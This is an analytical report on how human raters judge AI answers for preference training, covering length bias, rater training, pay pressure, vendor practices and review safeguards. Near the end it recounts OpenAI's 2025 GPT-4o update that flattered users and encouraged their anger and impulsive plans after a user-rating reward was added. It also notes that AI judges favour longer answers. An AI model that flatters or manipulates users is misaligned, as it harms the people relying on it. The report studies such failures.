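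The fourth procedure removed length from the workers' job altogether. They decided only whether a given fact appeared in the summary. If the summary was longer than the reference, the researchers then multiplied its score by

$$e^{(1-|s|/|r|)/2}$$

where |s| and |r| are the lengths of the summary and the reference. A summary 40% longer than the reference loses 18% of its score. This makes the penalty consistent, but it requires a reference of suitable length, which most questions to an AI assistant don't have.

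### Separate criteria or an overall choice

The form of a judgment can also change how much length influences it. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the lawyers compared some documents directly and scored others on detailed criteria, which deducted points for irrelevant material. They identified the better document 66.9% of the time by comparing directly but only 54.2% of the time by scoring, which took more than twice as long.

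Length may explain much of direct comparison's apparent advantage in accuracy. The better document was nearly always longer, and the later test with reversed lengths implied that quality itself added only about 7 points to a 50% chance of winning. Without the length difference, direct comparison might have found the better document about 57% of the time, not far above 54.2%. This rough estimate comes from a smaller set of pairs and assumes that the scores on separate criteria had no length bias.

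### Teaching a rule or rewording the question

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to follow a rule and then measured whether they did. Participants used a simple computer game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. They saw two short paths and chose the one they preferred.

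The researchers tried to promote two rules for comparing paths. The points rule is to prefer the path that has earned more points so far, and the decision rule is to prefer the path with better moves, even if those moves haven't earned points yet. Each rule determines which path is better, so the researchers could measure compliance without judging quality.

Thirty people were randomly assigned to three groups of ten: one group learned the first rule, one learned the second, and one served as a control. Training explained how to calculate the relevant quantity and included a detailed example and practice with feedback. Each person then judged 50 pairs. Both trained groups followed their rule significantly more closely than the control group did.

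Changing only the question had less effect. With nine people in each group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly towards the points rule. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no statistically significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to promote a third rule moved people significantly towards the decision rule instead. So a company that rewords its question can't assume raters' choices will move in the intended direction.

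The small effect of wording is less certain than it appears from the statistics. The tests seem to treat every choice as independent, but each group's choices came from only nine or ten people. If choices by the same person are correlated at 0.1, 500 choices by ten people carry about as much information as 85 independent ones. The researchers also replaced participants who misunderstood the task or didn't pay attention, which a company can't always do.

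Following a rule more closely didn't always produce better training data. The researchers used each group's choices to learn a reward function, then tested how well a vehicle guided by it performed. Compared with the control group's choices, those of people trained in the decision rule led to better performance, while those of people trained in the points rule led to worse performance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse performance to a technical limitation of learning from the points rule.

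Training on the points rule carried over to a second game with different scoring, but training on the decision rule did not. The researchers suspect that the decision rule was tiring to calculate. People also tended to follow it without training, which left less room for improvement. Raters who have practised a rule about padding on recipes may likewise fail to apply it to computer code if the rule takes much effort to use.

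### When examples teach the wrong lesson

Examples helped more than a written warning in Clark and colleagues' experiment, but people can also copy unintended features of an example. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, found this in 14 datasets of questions that crowdworkers had written to test language models. On average, the same few words, such as "How long", appeared in 73% of the examples in the instructions and about 61% of the questions that workers then wrote. In the Quoref dataset, 36% of the examples asked for the name of a person or thing, but nearly 60% of the collected questions did.

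To check that the examples caused the repetition, the researchers had ten people write questions with and without examples in the instructions. With examples, 68% of questions about the duration of events used "How long", compared with 38% without. For Quoref's pattern, the figures were 32% and 8%. The repetition also affected what models learned. On seven of the datasets, small models trained only on questions with the common pattern averaged 56 on new questions with that pattern and 42 on those without it.

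These workers were writing questions, and nobody has shown that raters copy examples in the same way. If they do, NVIDIA's worked examples for HelpSteer2-Preference could weaken its rule against padding, since no published example shows an answer losing because of padding. Just adding more examples may not help, because several of the datasets where workers exaggerated a pattern already had relatively many examples. A company could instead include some pairs in which the longer answer wins because of a necessary detail and others in which it loses because of padding, so that raters can't rely on length.

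### Warnings and shared standards in workplace appraisal

Psychologists have for decades compared two ways to train managers to rate employees. Rater error training warns managers about habits such as leniency (scoring everyone too highly) and the halo effect (letting one general impression influence every score). Frame-of-reference training teaches a shared standard for each criterion, usually through examples of good and poor performance. Bernardin and Buckley proposed it in 1981 as an alternative to error training, which had produced inconsistent results.

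Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) combined the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*. They considered accuracy separately from leniency and halo, because training can reduce those habits without making the scores more accurate. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) updated the analysis in *Rater training revisited* with more than four times as many studies, and concluded that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy.

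*The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamovlis, 1990) summarises earlier research in which shared standards improved accuracy more than error training, which warns raters about common scoring mistakes. Error training could also introduce "biased response sets", or habits of scoring a certain way regardless of performance. For example, managers who have learned to suspect high scores may mark everyone down, including people who deserve them.

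A warning about length could have the same effect. Suppose the longer answer really is better in 60 of 100 pairs and the shorter one in the other 40:

| | Chooses the longer answer when it is better | Chooses the longer answer when it is worse | Chooses the longer answer overall | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 60% | 72% | 64% |
| After a warning that lowers both rates | 60% | 40% | 52% | 60% |
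| After learning to recognise padding | 80% | 40% | 64% | 72% |

The warning reduces raters' preference for length more than the other training does, but it makes them less accurate, so a company that tracked only how often the longer answer won would choose the wrong method.

In appraisal research, "accuracy" usually means closeness to scores that experts have agreed on. When raters judge padding, this is much the same as following the guidelines, because the company decides what counts as padding. It is less reassuring when they judge factual correctness, because, as *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on language models, points out, raters can all agree and still be mistaken.

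Weak control groups may also have made frame-of-reference training look better than it was. *Rater training*, a later study of what makes the training work, criticises earlier research for this weakness. It used a stricter control group and still found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy. That fits the results for AI text, where practice examples did better than a written warning, though rating an employee is very different from comparing two answers.

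### Did the effects last?

A company needs its raters to follow a new rule for weeks or months, but the experiments on AI text and the computer game tested people only in the same session as the training. Woehr and Huffcutt's meta-analysis of appraisal training compares four outcomes, none of which measures how long the effects last.

A later test would have to allow for ordinary inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If a rater has a settled preference but expresses it only with probability *p*, and ties are ignored, the chance of choosing the same answer twice is

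$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

This equals 68% when *p* is 0.8. Raters who followed a new rule as well as on the first day could therefore reverse about a third of their choices. To find out whether raters were following the rule less over time, a company should compare how often they chose the padded answer in each session. It should also retest raters who never saw the rule, in case everyone's standards had drifted.

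Weak preferences were particularly inconsistent, so the researchers used only the "much better" judgments in their later tests of AI models. NVIDIA's rule of breaking ties in favour of the shorter answer applies to "slightly better" judgments, where a lasting effect would be hardest to detect.

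## Why do instructions go unheeded, and what helps raters follow them?

A rater can see at a glance that an answer has a neat table, but may need several minutes to find a wrong figure in it. Even at the faster pace in Jain and colleagues' study, about 25 sentences an hour, checking ten factual sentences across two answers would take 24 minutes. Many comparisons need less checking, but some of Google's raters have had as little as three minutes.

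### Deadlines and pay

That figure comes from documents described in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg report on the people who judged the chatbot's answers. Some earned as little as $14 an hour. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for the data vendor Appen, wrote to Congress that the pace could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He also said an automated system flagged raters who took their time. Google disputed this and said its suppliers set raters' pay, hours and tasks. Appen didn't respond.

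Paying raters by the task creates the same pressure without a deadline. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* includes an interview with Bisma Farooq, a journalist in India who worked for the vendor Invisible Technologies and earned more when she finished more tasks. She mostly labelled images and checked language, but raters paid this way to compare answers would have the same incentive.

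Suppose a hidden error turns up in a fraction *p* of comparisons, reviewers check a fraction *q* of finished work, and a rater whom they catch loses *F* dollars. If a search takes *t* minutes and the rater's time is worth *w* dollars a minute, searching pays only when

$$p\,q\,F > w\,t$$

Suppose a rater earns $16 an hour, a search takes six minutes, one comparison in five contains an error, and reviewers check half the work. Skipping a search saves the rater $1.60 worth of time and gets them caught one time in ten. Searching is therefore worthwhile only if getting caught costs the rater more than $16, an hour's pay. If reviewers miss half the errors in the work they check, that figure doubles to $32.

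Better pay doesn't remove the other obstacles. For *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, Bitter (2026) spoke to four people Uber had hired for AI training, three of them for Google projects. They earned more per hour than they had in similar jobs, but complained of chaotic scheduling and a lack of training. Neither company responded.

Raters who do little fact-checking are sometimes following the guideline. The Bard instructions told raters to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a "quick web search", and said that judging helpfulness did not require "a rigorous fact check". In one example, the instructions treated a wrong year for the film *Moonwalker*, in an answer about Michael Jackson, as a minor mistake.

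Google told Alba that some of the workers may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy, and that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models". If so, errors in these ratings may have distorted Google's measurements more than Bard's training. But raters who get used to judging quickly on one task may well do the same on another.

A rater's job can also consist largely of checking answers. Khaleda Khan, who worked at xAI for six months, told the Reuters Institute that much of her work was tracing how the chatbot Grok had reached its answers and correcting facts it had made up. She described breaking news as a major challenge. Darius Osborne, interviewed for the same article, labelled AI-generated videos for clarity and visual errors at Meta, so his account is little evidence of how Meta's raters compare written answers. The reporting on OpenAI's low-paid contractors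 in Kenya also covers different work, identifying violent and abusive content.

### Questions outside a rater's field

More time doesn't help a rater who can't judge what a search turns up. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports, from internal guidance seen by TechCrunch, that in December 2024 Google stopped letting raters at the contractor GlobalLogic skip tasks because they lacked specialised knowledge. Google had previously told raters without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to skip such tasks, but now told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't know. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

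Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings help measure its systems but do not directly affect its algorithms. A spokesperson added that someone without expertise could still comment on formatting.

That works if the company records formatting separately, but not if the rater has to give an overall preference. A rater who can't follow either of two proofs can still see which has clearer headings, and may choose that one. The reward model then learns to score proofs higher for clear headings, unless the developers use the rater's note to exclude the comparison.

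### Changing rules and nobody to ask

Laboratories and vendors routinely revise instructions between batches. When Google changed its rule about skipping mathematics prompts, for example, raters who had learned the old rule had to unlearn it. Changes are harder to notice in long documents, and the instructions that Alba saw were already convoluted.

Raters can cope with an unclear rule if someone will explain it. OpenAI answered the InstructGPT raters' questions in a shared chat room. The Bard contractors said they had no direct contact with Google beyond a comment box on each task and didn't know where the answers came from or where their feedback went.

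*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic barred content moderators from asking each other too many questions while expecting them to be 97% accurate. The restriction came during a union campaign. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google said that Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, was responsible for working conditions. Moderators do a different job from people comparing answers, but a rater under the same restriction who was unsure whether a paragraph counted as padding would have to decide alone, using personal taste where the guidelines were unclear.

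These accounts come from workers and documents. They make it plausible that revisions and isolation reduce compliance, but they don't show by how much because they don't include error rates before and after a change.

### When agreement becomes the target

Vendors often can't tell which answer is better, so they may check whether raters agree with each other. This can discourage raters from following a new rule. Suppose a guideline tells raters to reject padded answers, but 70% of them still choose the padded one. If a rater's bonus depends on matching a randomly chosen colleague, even a rater who agrees with the rule will match more often by ignoring it (70% of the time) than by following it (30%).

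Rewarding raters for agreeing with each other strengthens whichever habit is already more common. This is a problem for a company that has just rewritten its guideline to change that habit, because the reward favors the new rule only once more than half of the raters follow it. Removing raters who often disagree with others, as Scale AI did for HelpSteer2, could have a similar effect, although nothing published shows that HelpSteer2's raters started guessing what others would say.

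Gold items avoid the problem if the company takes the correct answers from the guideline. If it takes them from an earlier majority vote, it tests raters on how well they match the old habit.

### Work by people who ignore the guideline

Some raters may not be trying to judge the answers at all. Futurism describes internal documents, obtained by the magazine Inc., about Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme, which was supposed to provide specialists to train Google's systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and text written by GPT, and many still got paid. Scale AI told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards" to remove spam before customers received anything (quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management*, 2025).

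TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI labelled contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating" in spreadsheets it left open to the public. The labels don't show whether a rater could be marked "low quality" or "cheating" for choosing a correct but unpopular answer.

A Mercor spokeswoman said the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI answers and that contractors must install time-tracking software, Futurism reports. The software can show how long someone worked, but a rater can leave two answers open for ten minutes without reading them. A rater who asks a chatbot to choose also passes on its preferences, and AI judges have often favoured longer answers.

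Accounts for AI training work are also sold on a black market. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes an advertisement that showed the dashboard of an account at Outlier, a Scale AI company. Someone who buys an account may rate answers without having passed the vendor's test.

### What a qualification test filters out

A test is still an easy way to exclude people who are careless or have misunderstood the task. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, used one to select raters. The researchers invited 50 people through Prolific, all native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree and an approval rating above 99% on earlier work. To qualify, a person had to judge at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly. The researchers hired 16 people at $16 an hour, who spent about three minutes on each comparison.

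Nine out of ten is a strict threshold for someone who guesses. If a participant's chance of judging each pair correctly is *a*, the chance of passing is

$$10\,a^9(1-a)+a^{10}$$

A person choosing at random has about a 1% chance of passing the test, compared with 38% for someone who is right 80% of the time and 91% for someone who is right 95% of the time. But the test pairs were chosen to be easy to tell apart, and raters' habits about length matter most when answers are close. On the real comparisons, the raters who passed matched the most common choice of three colleagues only 67% of the time.

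Those raters leaned slightly towards shorter answers. Always picking the shorter answer would have matched their judgments 53.2% of the time, and always picking the longer one 43.1%. This comparison is fairer than in most datasets because Lyu and colleagues had balanced the pairs so that about half of the answers were longer than a standard answer and half were shorter. The preference varied sensibly with the task. On questions about a supplied passage, picking the shorter answer matched raters 65.6% of the time and picking the longer one 28.3%. When the task was to combine several documents, where more content is often useful, picking the longer answer matched raters more often, at 54.8% against 42.8%.

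Lyu and colleagues had no group of raters who skipped the test, so its effect is assumed. The guideline may have mattered as much, since the matching instructions for AI judges describe AI answers as "often verbose or repetitive" and include a question about whether they contain unrelated information. The shorter answers may also simply have been better.

A company could make such a test more relevant by including some pairs where the longer answer is better and some where it is worse, so that raters who always choose by length fail.

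### Detailed rules, marked passages and repeated review

A Chinese project combined many more safeguards. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes how 29 professional raters compared answers to train and test Chinese reward models. Each rater completed about 40 comparisons of three answers in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, and could use any tool to check facts. The project assigned tasks by expertise and past performance.

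The general guideline covered harmlessness, truthfulness and helpfulness. Under helpfulness, raters were to avoid rewarding "excessive or redundant information". Each type of prompt also had its own rules for balancing these criteria, with detailed examples. With rules like these, a company can require a short answer to a simple factual question and fuller working for a mathematics problem.

Raters scored each answer from 0 to 5, then ranked the answers. They broke ties by overall preference, without detailed criteria. As a result, they relied on taste instead of the project's careful rules in the close cases where a rule about padding would be most useful.

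Raters also had to highlight the faulty part of an answer. Highlighting should make vague complaints harder and speed up review, because a reviewer can check the marked sentence without rereading the whole answer. It might also help with padding, since a rater has to decide which paragraph the user could do without. It can't help with errors the rater didn't notice, or with omissions such as a missing safety warning, because there is no text to highlight.

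Two raters worked independently on each prompt and had to reach 90% agreement. They discussed differences by referring to the guideline rather than their personal judgment, and passed unresolved cases to more senior teams. A rater who follows an unpopular rule can therefore win a disagreement by citing the guideline, although a persuasive colleague could still talk them into a wrong rating.

One team then reviewed 30% of the work, and another independently reviewed 30%. If each sample was random, 49% of the judgments reached the final research team without either review. To test the reviewers, the project also hid items with agreed answers among the review tasks. Later teams could reject work that earlier teams had approved.

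Even so, about 20% of the judgments on public prompts and 22% on real users' prompts conflicted with the final rankings. Different raters had compared overlapping groups of answers, so agreement within each group did not guarantee a consistent order across all the groups.

Some preference for length remained. Wen and colleagues found that raters tended to choose the longer answer when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though neither tendency was strong. In the test set, which was judged entirely by people, preferred answers averaged 2% to 4% fewer characters than rejected ones. In the part of the training data that people judged, preferred answers were about 2% longer. GPT-4o judged the rest of the training data and was explicitly told not to let length affect its choices, but the answers it preferred were 16% longer.

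The human figures compare well with those for HelpSteer3, where preferred answers were 4% to 19% longer, but the answers, languages and raters all differed. The CHEEMS team had refined its review process for more than six months beforehand. It didn't report results from adding or removing individual safeguards, so the separate effects of passage marking, detailed rules and hidden test items are assumed.

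### Measures with some separate evidence

Other studies have isolated some of the remaining measures, usually on tasks that differ from routine preference work.

| Measure | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|
| Gold items | They identified accurate raters in Liu, Cai and colleagues' experiment, which didn't test whether they made raters follow a new rule. |
| Separate scores | Wu and Aji measured no significant improvement among crowdworkers in how they treated factual errors. |
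| Required reasons | A benefit is assumed. Wu's experiment showed that reasons can be unreliable, but didn't test whether requiring them improves choices. |
| Specialist raters | The benefit is unknown, because Huang and colleagues tested specialists without a group of non-specialists for comparison. |
| Feedback on early work | Practice with explanations helped slightly in Clark and colleagues' experiment. Its effect on a vendor's early batches is assumed. |

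Gold items and feedback probably work better together. Gold items can reveal that a rater keeps choosing padded answers, but the rater can't correct the habit without learning which choices were wrong. Feedback is more useful early, before the rater has repeated the mistake across hundreds of comparisons. The company then has to test raters on new items, or it will only find out whether they remember the answers.

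### Ratings from people who read no guideline

Tests and feedback can't be used on the ordinary users whose reactions also influence training. A user who clicks thumbs-up hasn't agreed to put correctness first. Users often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may mistake a confident error for a fact. They can better judge whether an answer was too long for them, but a click doesn't show whether length was the reason for it.

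In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought they had probably amplified the problem. It also suspected that changes to memory and to how the model used newer data had contributed.

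A small calculation shows how an extra reward can overturn a preference. Suppose the main signal gives a flattering answer one point less than a plain one, while user ratings give it two points more. If user ratings have a weight *w* and the main signal has the remaining 1 − *w*, the flattering answer's advantage is

$$2w-(1-w)=3w-1$$

The plain answer wins when *w* is 0.2 and the flattering one wins when *w* is 0.4, even if raters follow their guideline perfectly in both cases. OpenAI didn't publish its actual weights.

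OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and the company had people who knew the document well test a model update. Some of them thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the formal tests before release specifically tracked sycophancy, and users in a small trial, who had never seen the Model Spec, seemed to like the update. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

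OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good, and to improve those trials. It also planned to invite some users to try certain models early and give direct feedback. In the post, OpenAI announced no change to how ChatGPT collects thumbs ratings. Volunteer testers may explain their reactions in more detail than a click allows, but they will also judge by their own standards unless OpenAI gives them a guideline.
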